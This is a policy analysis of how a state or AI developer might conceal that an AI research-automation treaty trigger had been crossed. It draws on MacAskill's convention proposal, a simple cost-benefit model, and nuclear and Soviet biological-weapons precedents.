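# Hiding an AI research milestone so that treaty obligations never begin

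## What would it mean to hide that an AI trigger had been crossed?

Some proposed agreements on artificial intelligence would impose no duties on a state when it signs. The duties would begin later, once AI systems had taken over a stated share of the work of AI research. This condition is the trigger, and a crossing occurs when a state, or a developer under its jurisdiction, meets it. A crossing starts the activated obligations, which might include a pause in AI development or visits from inspectors. A state that keeps quiet about a crossing may never become bound by these obligations, a weakness that an ordinary prohibition doesn't share.

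AI research automation means using AI systems to build better AI systems. The work includes writing code for experiments and training runs, and choosing which experiments are worth trying, a skill researchers call research taste. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence and found that AI is improving rapidly at coding, with less clear signs of improvement in research taste. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated 2028 for full automation. It is less certain that automation has sped up AI progress so far. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its recent Mythos models are on a steeper trend of improvement, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup in its data as of August 2026.

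The worry is what happens if AI systems take over the whole process. In the most concerning scenarios that IFP considers, capability jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos brought in cybersecurity could come every week or every day, with fewer humans overseeing the work. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. But slowing down now would mean giving up benefits, such as new medicines, because of a forecast that is still disputed.

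A conditional promise partly avoids this problem. Someone who expects automation to stall gives up very little by agreeing to slow down if it doesn't, and someone who expects an explosion gets a commitment for the case that matters. IFP makes roughly this argument for its "if-then" scheme, which would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A developer that exceeded one would have incentives to move computing power and staff to safety work or new applications. The drawback is that a state may promise a lot because it never expects to have to follow through.

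### MacAskill's convention

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed an agreement of this kind in February 2026, called an "intelligence explosion convention". He uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period, perhaps only months or a few years long, in which AI speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

MacAskill would start by defining a threshold, in effect the trigger, that marks the beginning of that period. A panel of leading experts would decide when it had been crossed, using technical benchmarks as guidelines. These could include scores on AI tests, measures of AI investment and macroeconomic indicators. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month after the crossing. It would use the month to hold a convention to draft treaties on matters such as further AI development, new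 weapons of mass destruction and the use of resources in space. Other countries could send delegates, provided they also verifiably paused and did nothing aggressive in the meantime, such as stealing model weights (an AI model's trained parameters). MacAskill expects the United States would probably keep the final say.

Much depends on when the trigger comes. MacAskill wants it late enough for politicians to see that an explosion may be near, and for delegates to have good AI help with their deliberations. He also wants it early enough that no country has pulled far ahead, so that other states can still apply pressure with ordinary threats, such as refusing to supply essential equipment. A fixed trigger also turns a gradual process into a single event, which he thinks would make it easier for politicians to act.

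MacAskill published the plan as work in progress, on a line of research that he didn't intend to continue, so some gaps are to be expected. The important one for concealment is that he doesn't explain how the expert panel would get its evidence about the benchmarks, or what would follow if a developer withheld it. He answers seven objections, including that the leading country would rather charge ahead than pause and that a very fast takeoff would outpace the whole procedure, but none concerns a crossing that the panel never hears about. He mentions verification only for the pause, when everyone would already know about the crossing.

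The panel could gather some of its evidence without the developer. Economic statistics and much of the data on investment are public, and experts can test any model that a company has released. But a trigger based on research automation depends on what happens inside a laboratory: how much of the coding and choosing of experiments the AI systems do, and how much faster the next model improves as a result. A company can also use a model internally without selling access to it, and IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between internal and public models. Anthropic and Epoch AI already read the trend differently, even though Anthropic publishes results. A panel would have much less evidence about a company that published nothing.

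### The steps from crossing to obligation

Several steps lie between the event in the laboratory and the duty to stop. In a treaty modelled on MacAskill's plan they would run like this:

1. Crossing: a developer's systems reach the stated degree of automation. People inside the company know, or could work it out from their own records.
2. Declaration or detection: the party itself states that it has crossed, or another party obtains evidence that it has.
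3. Determination: the body that the agreement empowers, here the expert panel, formally finds that the party has met the trigger condition.
4. Activated obligations: the pause begins and the convention meets.

If a developer stays silent about a crossing, the chain breaks at the second step, because even competent, independent and quick experts have nothing to rule on. The hidden period is the time between a crossing and its declaration or detection. During this period, the developer continues the research that the agreement is meant to interrupt.

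Suppose a company crosses the trigger on 1 March and reports it, and the panel needs two weeks to decide. The pause then runs from mid-March to mid-April. If the company instead stays silent and another government finds out on 1 September, the panel rules in mid-September and the same one-month pause starts six months late. That delay could defeat the purpose of the plan. MacAskill places the trigger early so that other countries can still push back against the leader, but if research is speeding up, the leader could be well past that point after six months.

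For very fast takeoffs, MacAskill suggests settling the terms in advance and having the pause start as soon as the trigger is crossed. This would save the time that governments might otherwise spend arguing after the panel's decision. It wouldn't shorten the hidden period, because somebody still has to report the crossing before anyone else knows about it.

It also matters who hides the crossing. A company might hide it from its own government, which could then tell its treaty partners in good faith, but wrongly, that nothing had happened. Or the company might inform the government, and officials might decide not to tell other states. Only in the second case have officials chosen to deceive a treaty partner, though the two cases could look identical from abroad. In MacAskill's plan, only the United States promises to pause, and he assumes it is more than a month ahead of its rivals, so an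 American company or the American government would be the one with a crossing to hide. A treaty would need the same promise from every state that might cross the trigger.

### Declaring, refusing and hiding

A government that knows an AI trigger has been crossed on its territory can declare the crossing and comply. It can renege openly by acknowledging that the obligations apply, or would apply, and refusing them or leaving the agreement. Or it can hide the crossing, which is a form of covert defection, meaning that it secretly breaks the agreement while appearing to keep it.

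If the leading country openly reneges, the other parties lose the pause, but they know where the leader stands and can respond by dropping their own restraint or withholding supplies. MacAskill takes the possibility of open reneging seriously. He argues that the United States would have reasons to keep its word, because pausing would lower the risk that other countries steal its model weights, interrupt its supply chain or attack pre-emptively. He also imagines a "Union of Concerned Computer Scientists" whose members would continue machine learning research after the trigger was crossed only if the United States kept to the plan.

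These pressures work only if others know that a state has crossed the trigger. A rival has no reason to cut off equipment over a promise that, as far as it can tell, doesn't apply yet. The scientists' union is a partial exception, since some of its members might work inside the company and be among the first to notice. But MacAskill has them withhold their labor and doesn't mention raising the alarm.

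In a treaty among several states, hiding could also put honest parties at a disadvantage. If each party's pause depended on its own crossing, a state that crossed second and declared it would have to stop, and would fall behind a state that had crossed first, hidden it and kept going.

Hiding is hard to distinguish from refusing when the trigger is vague. Automation is hard to measure, and a government may sincerely believe, or find it convenient to believe, that its leading company falls just short of the stated degree of automation. The government defects covertly when it withholds the evidence others need to judge that claim. If it hands over its evidence and argues the point before the panel, it isn't hiding anything, even if it is wrong.

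### How a trigger differs from a standing ban

A standing ban forbids an activity from the start, so doing the work is itself the breach, and anyone who discovers the work has found the violation. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention this way, by running a secret weapons program while a party to it. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a standing ban on artificial superintelligence. She was talking about action by Congress, not a treaty, but an international ban would work the same way.

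Under a trigger, the same laboratory may be lawful. Until the trigger is crossed, a company can put as many AI agents to work on AI research as it can afford. An inspector who sees thousands of them running experiments has learned only that research is under way, which the agreement permits. To establish a breach, the inspector would have to show that the automation had passed the degree stated in the agreement and that the party had failed to declare it. A state hiding a crossing may only have to conceal one fact about a publicly known program, whereas a state secretly violating a ban has to conceal the whole program.

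What counts as a breach depends on whether the obligations begin when the trigger is crossed or when the panel determines that it has been. In the first case, a developer that hides the crossing and keeps working puts its state in violation of the pause from that day, even though nobody outside can prove it until later. In the second case, research during the hidden period stays lawful, and the only possible breach is a missing or false declaration, so there is no breach if the agreement contains no duty to declare.

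On a literal reading, MacAskill's plan belongs with this last case. The panel decides whether the crossing has happened, the pause depends on its decision, and nobody has a duty to tell the panel anything. A company that withheld its results would break no promise, and neither would a government that let it. A treaty could fix this by requiring each party to declare at fixed intervals whether it has crossed the trigger. Staying silent would then violate the treaty, and a false "no" would be a lie on the record. The other parties would still need a way to detect the lie.

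### What governments have agreed so far

No AI treaty with a trigger of this kind appears to be in force, and the closest thing to a forum for one is a series of talks between the United States and China. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November, according to both governments' statements in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes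 this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but by 4 December there was no sign in the press that it had taken place or produced a result.

A treaty looks distant. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times before the Shenzhen meeting, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But even the modest incident channel raises a small version of the concealment problem, because a government can't respond to an incident that the other side hides. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary published in October, argues that the channel can't rest on a verbal understanding. The two sides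 would have to settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. IFP wants the United States to go further and use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and prepare ways of verifying them.

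## Why would a state hide a crossing instead of openly refusing to comply?

A government that wants its laboratories to keep working after a crossing can hide the crossing or openly refuse to pause. The research continues either way, but other states respond differently, and hiding the crossing adds the burden of keeping a secret.

### The case for hiding

A state that openly refuses to comply risks the pressures MacAskill mentions, such as withheld supplies or stolen model weights, and its rivals may speed up their own programs. A state that hides the crossing avoids all of this for as long as the secret lasts. It also keeps its reputation for honoring agreements, which it may need in later negotiations.

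The pause has risks for the leader. In the convention plan that Forethought published, MacAskill accepts that a pause would give countries that are behind another month to steal model weights, though he thinks they would gain more by joining the convention. He also accepts that a month might be too much to give up if the leader is only a few months ahead. So a leader in a close race has more reason to hide a crossing than one with a comfortable lead.

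Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has argued that AI developers would choose secrecy even without a treaty. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, he predicted that the leaders of a project that built AGI would hide it while using it to automate their own research. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that developers typically announced a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first existed, and he expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer. They would fear that the news would cause a public backlash and make competitors race harder, and privately they might also fear being shut down or slowed. Kokotajlo compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid it from Congress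 partly because they feared that Congress would cut off the money.

Without a treaty, a project's leaders may fear that someone would try to stop them, but they can only guess. A treaty trigger would make this nearly certain, because announcing the milestone would start a pause.

Kokotajlo also expects the company to tell the White House. An employee who leaked the project might get it closed if the president hadn't known about it, but a president who already supported it would regard that employee as a traitor. Once told about the crossing, officials would themselves be deceiving the treaty partners.

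Part of his argument counts against hiding, though. Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying and hacking, whether or not the American public knows. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If he is right, secrecy mostly keeps the news from voters and legislators. It might still delay the pause, because a government that learned of a crossing from a spy may not want to show its evidence to an expert panel.

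### The case for refusing openly

A state may have a legal right to refuse. Most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty* explains that a member can leave on three months' notice. The member must determine that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests" (treaty wording quoted in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*), but it makes this judgment itself. After leaving, it has no further duties under the treaty, and international inspectors lose their routine access.

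Iranian legislators submitted an urgent bill to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in March 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on the country's nuclear sites. They argued that the treaty had failed to protect Iran. One of them, Ebrahim Rezaei, added that the United States had left more than 60 international organizations and conventions, so nobody in the West should be surprised if Iran left one. But in mid-November a senior lawmaker was still calling for withdrawal, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). Iran's leaders may expect serious consequences if they leave openly, or they may find the threat of leaving more useful than leaving.

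The notice period for withdrawal would matter a great deal in an AI treaty. Suppose a treaty requires three months' notice and a crossing starts a one-month pause. A state that gives notice on the day of its crossing would have to observe the whole pause. To avoid the pause legally, it would have to give notice about three months before the crossing, which would reveal that it expected to cross. A state that didn't expect the crossing would have to break the treaty openly, hide the crossing or comply.

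Open refusal also avoids the problems that secrecy causes. The political scientist Vipin Narang says in IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017) that the pressure to hide a weapons program makes it less efficient and gives other countries time to find it. The United States has similar problems when it protects its own military secrets. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how it tells so few people about some programs that the officials who should be planning around them don't know the details. Players in classified war games may have to trust that a secret weapon exists and will work, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust". *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) adds that a secret weapon may perform badly in battle because its users couldn't practice with it under realistic conditions.

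A developer hiding a crossing would have comparable problems. It would have to keep its staff quiet, turn away outside testers and perhaps hold back products that revealed its progress. But secrecy may be easier to maintain in AI than in weapons. Kokotajlo argues that automated research needs fewer humans than earlier secret projects at technology companies did, so fewer people could leak.

A secret advantage also can't deter anyone or attract customers. Green and Long illustrate the military problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The Soviets haven't told anyone about the machine, so it fails to prevent the attack. A state whose automated laboratories gave it a military edge couldn't deter anyone with that edge while hiding it. The company that owned the laboratories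 couldn't sell a model while keeping the model's existence secret.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) examines when a state in a long peacetime rivalry should give up a military secret for political gain. It focuses on capabilities that depend on secrecy to work. A method of tracking submarines, for example, may stop working once the enemy learns about it and builds quieter submarines, whereas a new tank would still work. The United States lost much of its ability to track Soviet missile submarines this way after a spy ring told the Soviets about it, and took years to recover some of that ability. Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability it could replace, especially if it doubts that the adversary can respond effectively.

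Their shorter article gives an example of each choice. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a program called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command systems. It kept quiet about the program because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. By contrast, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defense communications. The intercepts proved the Soviets were lying about the shootdown. Revealing them risked less because changing the communications system would have been expensive for the Soviets, and the United States had other ways of listening.

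Automated AI research is more like the tank, because it keeps working after rivals find out about it. That would make a crossing fairly safe to reveal, except that under a treaty trigger the news starts a pause, which gives rivals an effective response. Rivals may also be able to cut off the leader's supply of equipment, at least around the time of MacAskill's early trigger. By Green and Long's reasoning, this is when the leader has most reason to hide a crossing. Once the leader is too far ahead for anyone to stop, it loses less by refusing openly.

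That extrapolates from weapons to treaty duties, and the main evidence in *Conceal or Reveal?* is a single extended case study of Cold War antisubmarine warfare. In *Correspondence*, a published exchange about the article, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discussed the risk that technology spreads. In AI, news that automated research works might itself help rivals by showing them that the approach is worth copying.

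A state might also reveal part of the secret. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft were effective, while apparently feeding them false information about how stealth worked. Holmes likewise recommends showing what a weapon can do and hiding the technical data. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft as cases in which the United States chose what to show and when.

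A treaty trigger based on research automation would allow partial disclosure. A government could display a powerful new model, and let its developer sell it, while claiming that human researchers had done most of the work. It would get the deterrence and the revenue without the pause the treaty requires. But nobody might believe that claim if the model were too good.

### Breakout and sneak-out

Nuclear experts have argued for years about whether a state that wanted a bomb would race for it in view of inspectors or build it in secret. Reuters' *Big powers aim to tackle any Iran bomb sneakout risk* (2014) describes two fears Western governments had about Iran. In a "breakout", Iran would suddenly show that it could explode an atomic bomb. In a "sneak-out", it would secretly build a plant to enrich uranium for a bomb, while inspectors could visit only the sites it had declared.

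Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, thought American negotiators were making a mistake by concentrating on breakout and seeking to limit the number of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) at Iran's declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had found six countries in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had concealed activities they had a duty to report, and none had tried to divert declared material while inspectors were watching it.

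Acton considers this choice rational because inspectors would probably notice if Iran removed even a small quantity of enriched uranium from a declared site, whereas a secret plant is harder to find. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) also concludes that safeguards like the IAEA's should be able to detect diversion from declared sites. According to Crisis Group, American intelligence agencies had long expected Iran to sneak out if it decided to build a bomb. Even after its secret enrichment sites were exposed in 2002, Iran began preparing another one inside a mountain near Qom.

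Acton's six cases are good evidence that states that cheat prefer secret sites to monitored ones. They are weaker evidence that states prefer hiding to leaving a treaty, because they come from a list of violators, which would leave out any state that gave notice and withdrew before doing anything forbidden.

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, so a state that cheats has to use an undeclared site. AI research can look much the same before and after a crossing. If a research milestone triggers a treaty's obligations, a state may therefore be able to hide the crossing at a declared data center, without needing a secret one.

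In *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang gives a reason why some states hide their pursuit of nuclear weapons and others don't. He distinguishes four strategies: hedging, sprinting, sheltered pursuit and hiding. A state that hedges keeps the option of a bomb open without committing to build one. Only major powers can sprint, or pursue a bomb as fast as possible, according to a 2024 NDU Press review of the book. Other states have to worry that someone will stop them. A few find shelter with a major power that needs them for something else, as Pakistan did with the United States after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Narang expects most future seekers of the bomb to hide, according to the Arms Control Association's review.

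Hiding a nuclear weapons program risks military attack and severe sanctions. Narang counts only South Africa as a success among the ten states that tried to build a bomb in secret. That count depends partly on which states qualify as hiders, since IndraStra's earlier profile of Narang also describes North Korea's secretive program as a success.

This record may be a poor guide to an AI crossing. The United States and China are the most likely to cross first, and nobody can easily force either of them to comply through bombing or sanctions. On Narang's account, states like these can act openly. But a major power may still choose secrecy, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons program. Another difference is that a secret nuclear program gives a state little until it has a bomb, while a state that hides a crossing benefits from the first month because its research continues. It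 could benefit overall even if it was sure it would eventually be found out.

### How the gain depends on the agreement

Under a standing ban, a state that secretly continued the banned work would gain on rivals that complied. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes such a ban, which would halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications available.

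AI Futures Project considered this temptation in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which China could run a covert project under an agreement with the United States. To win, the project would have to stay undetected and progress fast enough. The forecasters put the chance of this at less than 10% and concluded that the project wouldn't be worth attempting. A reader objected that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by signing and cheating even if its project never won. But China would get most of that gain by signing and complying, so the objection is a good reason to sign but a weaker reason to cheat.

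When crossing a milestone triggers the treaty's obligations, a state that hides the crossing may leave its rivals free to continue too. Suppose an automated laboratory makes three months of ordinary progress every month, while a rival's ordinary laboratory makes one month of progress. The table shows how the leader's advantage would change each month, assuming that secrecy doesn't slow the leader down and that rivals infer nothing from its silence.

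| Agreement | Leader complies | Leader hides | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing ban on everyone | 0 | +3 | 3 |
| Trigger: only the state that crosses must pause | −1 | +2 | 3 |
| Trigger: one crossing makes everyone pause | 0 | +2 | 2 |

If only the state that crosses has to pause, declaring a crossing lets the leader's rivals catch up. The leader has less to gain from hiding it if one crossing makes every state pause, because declaring then preserves its lead. Hiding the crossing would let the leader avoid its own obligations, but its rivals could keep working too, so it would gain almost nothing if automation hardly sped up its research.

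Refusing openly under this last kind of agreement would also give the leader +2 at first, if its rivals responded by dropping their own pause. Hiding is better only because it avoids alarming them. Alarmed rivals might work harder, cut off supplies or do something worse, so the value of hiding depends on how much damage they could do.

### A model of the choice

A simple model, devised for this report with invented numbers, shows how the risk of exposure affects the decision. A state that hides gains g each month, after subtracting the burdens of secrecy. Other states expose it at a constant monthly rate h, so h = 0.05 means roughly a 5% chance each month. When they do, the state suffers a penalty S and complies from then on. Complying from the start is worth 0.

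The chance that the secret survives for t months is e^(−ht). Adding up the monthly gains over a period of T months, weighted by the chance that the secret has survived, gives an expected gain of g(1 − e^(−hT))/h. The chance of exposure at some point in the period is 1 − e^(−hT), so the expected penalty is S(1 − e^(−hT)). Subtracting the penalty from the gain gives:

Value of hiding = (1 − e^(−hT)) × (g/h − S)

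The first bracket is positive whenever there is any risk of exposure, so the sign depends on the second. Hiding beats complying only when h is below g/S. This means that the average life of a secret with no time limit, 1/h months, must be longer than the S/g months of gains needed to cover the penalty. The length of the period changes how much the state wins or loses by hiding, but not this cutoff.

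In this example, g = 2, S = 20 and T = 12, so the penalty equals ten months of gains and the cutoff is h = 0.10. The last two columns of the table show what the state would do if it could also renege openly, with open reneging worth 6 in the first of them and −3 in the second.

| Monthly rate of exposure (h) | Chance of exposure within a year | Value of hiding | Best choice if reneging is worth 6 | Best choice if reneging is worth −3 |
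|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45% | 9.0 | Hide | Hide |
| 0.08 | 62% | 3.1 | Renege openly | Hide |
| 0.10 | 70% | 0 | Renege openly | Hide or comply |
| 0.20 | 91% | −9.1 | Renege openly | Comply |

When open reneging is worth 6, the state hides as long as h is below about 0.064, which corresponds to a 54% chance of exposure within the year. Above that rate it reneges openly, and it never complies, however good detection becomes. The switch to open reneging still helps the other parties, who at least know that the state isn't complying. Better detection produces compliance only if open reneging is also worth less than complying, as in the last column.

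The model leaves out several things that could change the answer, including a government's uncertainty about h. Suppose a government thinks h is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18. Hiding would be worth nothing at the average, 0.10, but its expected value is about 4.6, because the state gains more if detection turns out to be weak than it loses if detection turns out to be strong. A government that decided by expected value would therefore find hiding more attractive when it was unsure about detection, though a cautious one might not.

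A lead could also become irreversible. Narang argues that a state that succeeds in hiding a nuclear program permanently changes the balance of power, and a long enough head start in automated research might do the same. Suppose keeping the secret for the full twelve months brings an additional benefit worth 30. At h = 0.10, hiding is then worth about 9 instead of 0, and it remains better than complying until h reaches about 0.146. Penalties that arrive after the lead has become irreversible may not matter to the state.

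A state caught hiding a crossing might still not comply. It could hide first and refuse openly once caught, and North Korea has used both concealment and open refusal. That option makes hiding more valuable, because the research can continue after exposure.

The model also leaves out two factors that favor compliance, which are any benefit of a pause to the state that pauses and a government's wish to keep its word. A government that feared what its own automated laboratories might produce could regard each extra month of research as a loss. Then g would be negative, and the government would do better to declare the crossing even if nobody could ever find out about it.

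## What did the Soviet Biopreparat program show about secret violation?

No other state could have forced the Soviet Union to join a ban on biological weapons, but it joined one and secretly broke it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, calls the Soviet effort by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. More than half of its staff worked for Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian biotechnology organization.

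### A ban without inspectors

Britain proposed a worldwide ban on biological weapons in 1968. Each country would have had to identify the facilities that could make such weapons and let an international agency inspect them, according to Samore (2021) in *Bioweapons research is banned by an international treaty but nobody is checking*. In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American offensive program and backed the British proposal.

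The Soviet Union opposed it at first. Leitenberg (2014) explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that, until then, negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. In 1971 the Soviet government changed its position but would only support a ban without the inspections. The United States and Britain gave way because they considered Soviet membership essential.

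The result was the Biological Weapons Convention, which the three countries signed in April 1972 and which took effect in March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. They may still work with dangerous pathogens for peaceful or protective purposes, such as making vaccines, and the treaty has no procedure for checking what a laboratory's work is for.

While diplomats were finishing the treaty, the Soviet leadership was deciding to expand its biological weapons program. The program dated from about 1928 but had stagnated by the late 1960s, and the leadership now wanted to use genetic engineering to make pathogens more useful as weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971 and says that a top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat.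 The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* instead attributes Biopreparat's creation to a secret decree that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev issued in 1973. Russia still keeps the documents secret, so outsiders can't settle the date. On either account, the buildup began before the treaty's ban became binding in March 1975 and continued afterward.

### How the program stayed hidden

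Biopreparat answered to the Soviet military directorate in charge of biological weapons, but it looked like part of the country's large, established civilian biotechnology industry, which made drugs and dietary supplements. The cover was partly true, because Biopreparat also did real pharmaceutical research. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, later said that its civilian identity let it take up genetic engineering and deal with Western scientists without attracting much suspicion.

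Officials compartmentalized knowledge within the program and required a special clearance for access, which very few people had at the start. Zilinskas says that the program had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because, unlike them, it was about to become illegal. Biopreparat's own managers didn't know how the leadership made its decisions. Between 1990 and 1993, researchers interviewed former Soviet military planners at length about strategy and weapons, but the two volumes of results don't contain the words "biology" or "biological".

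The authorities also hid accidents. In the early 1970s, smallpox virus from an open-air weapons test infected a scientist on a research ship, who carried the disease back to the port of Aralsk. Soviet health authorities kept the outbreak secret, and NTI thinks Western intelligence agencies didn't know about it at the time.

Estimates of the program's size differ a little:

| Source | Biopreparat | Whole program |
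|---|---|---|
| NTI | 30,000 to 40,000 staff, including about 9,000 key scientists and engineers; about 38 facilities by 1990 | About 65,000 staff |
| Alibek (1999), in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* | About 32,000 staff; 40 facilities | Biopreparat had "over half" of staff and facilities |
| Alibek, in *Biohazard* | More than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan | No total in his description of the sites |

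These figures aren't independent of each other, since much of what outsiders know about the program comes from Alibek. They also include people who did civilian work, because some Biopreparat facilities had nothing to do with weapons.

Even so, thousands of people must have known that their work had a military purpose. The former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. Yet the first defector from the program didn't reach the West until 1989. This is evidence that a secret won't necessarily leak just because many people know it.

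### Why Moscow signed and then cheated

A refusal to sign would have warned other governments that the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons. They could have worked harder on vaccines and other defenses, and the United States might have restarted its own program, which Nixon had just closed.

Surprise matters a great deal for biological weapons because an enemy who knows about a pathogen can prepare for it. In Green and Long's terms, this makes them more like a method of tracking submarines than like a tank. Zilinskas concludes that Soviet planners wanted weapons that their adversaries didn't know about and so couldn't defend against. Hidden weapons couldn't deter anyone, but Moscow couldn't possess them openly once it had signed the treaty. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the secret as one of six factors behind the decision, and the lack of inspectors must have helped.

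Signing also suited Soviet diplomacy, because Brezhnev was trying to improve relations with the United States. He reportedly told a Politburo meeting in 1971 that the country needed Western credits, agriculture and technology for a while, but that it would continue "massive military programs" in the meantime and return to a more aggressive foreign policy by the mid-1980s.

Some of the people who pushed for the program had their own reasons for wanting it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West after the state suppressed genetics for decades. In a possibly apocryphal remark, he said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Former weapons scientists agreed that he did more than anyone to win political backing for the program.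 His military ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, who had to answer fellow officers who thought that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary.

Brezhnev showed little interest in military details and left most of them to the defense ministry. The people who argued for the program stood to gain money and influence from it, whereas the whole country would suffer if it were exposed. This complicates any model in which a state weighs the gains from cheating against the risk of exposure. An AI company that wanted to keep its automated laboratories running could influence its government in a similar way.

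Soviet officials may also have believed that the United States was cheating. In August 1967 a secret decree reviewed evidence of an extensive American chemical and biological weapons program, which did exist at the time, and called for matching Soviet preparations. After Nixon ended the biological part of the program, American officials invited the press to watch the weapons being destroyed. But the Soviet health minister visited former weapons facilities in August 1972 and complained that his tour was superficial. Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had just moved the work to companies and universities.

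American intelligence agencies made this suspicion worse. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States ran a covert disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a clandestine biological weapons program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake". In *Polyakov's Run*, the former intelligence analyst Garthoff (2000) asks whether the Americans were "a little too clever". Dmitri Polyakov was a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the United States and passed on false reports that the American program had survived Nixon's decision.

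It isn't clear how much the deception mattered. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say only that it may have strengthened a belief Soviet officials already held. Zilinskas argues in his 2016 paper that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth, because they could read the raw reports. That argument is weaker if Americans fabricated some of those reports. The scientists interviewed had no access to top-level decisions, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that even the 2012 book couldn't definitively explain why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons.

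An AI agreement could have the same problem. A government that thinks its rival has already reached the milestone in secret will see little reason to declare that it has reached it too. A state could encourage this belief by exaggerating its laboratories' progress, perhaps to discourage competitors.

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Western intelligence already suspected the city's military microbiology facility, Compound 19, of weapons work.

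According to Wampler and Blanton's *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001), the first reports appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. The CIA initially judged that it didn't have enough evidence to blame a weapons facility. As more details emerged in early 1980, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and signs that the Soviet defense minister had visited. The United States had collected this evidence months earlier, but its analysts didn't know where to look until the reports came out.

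Soviet officials said that people had eaten meat from infected animals. The cover story was plausible because anthrax had occurred naturally in the region for generations and livestock south of the city had died of it. Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals published the official version, and the authorities kept foreign investigators out. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented this account in the United States. They reported 96 cases, 79 from eating meat and 17 from infection through the skin.

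The story persuaded some capable people, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons. The CIA had asked him to examine its evidence, and he doubted that the secondhand reports from Soviet doctors were reliable. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time told Meselson that he hadn't noticed anything unusual. In 1989 Meselson testified to the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. He had reason to be careful, since the United States had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia during the same period, and that accusation turned out to be unsubstantiated.

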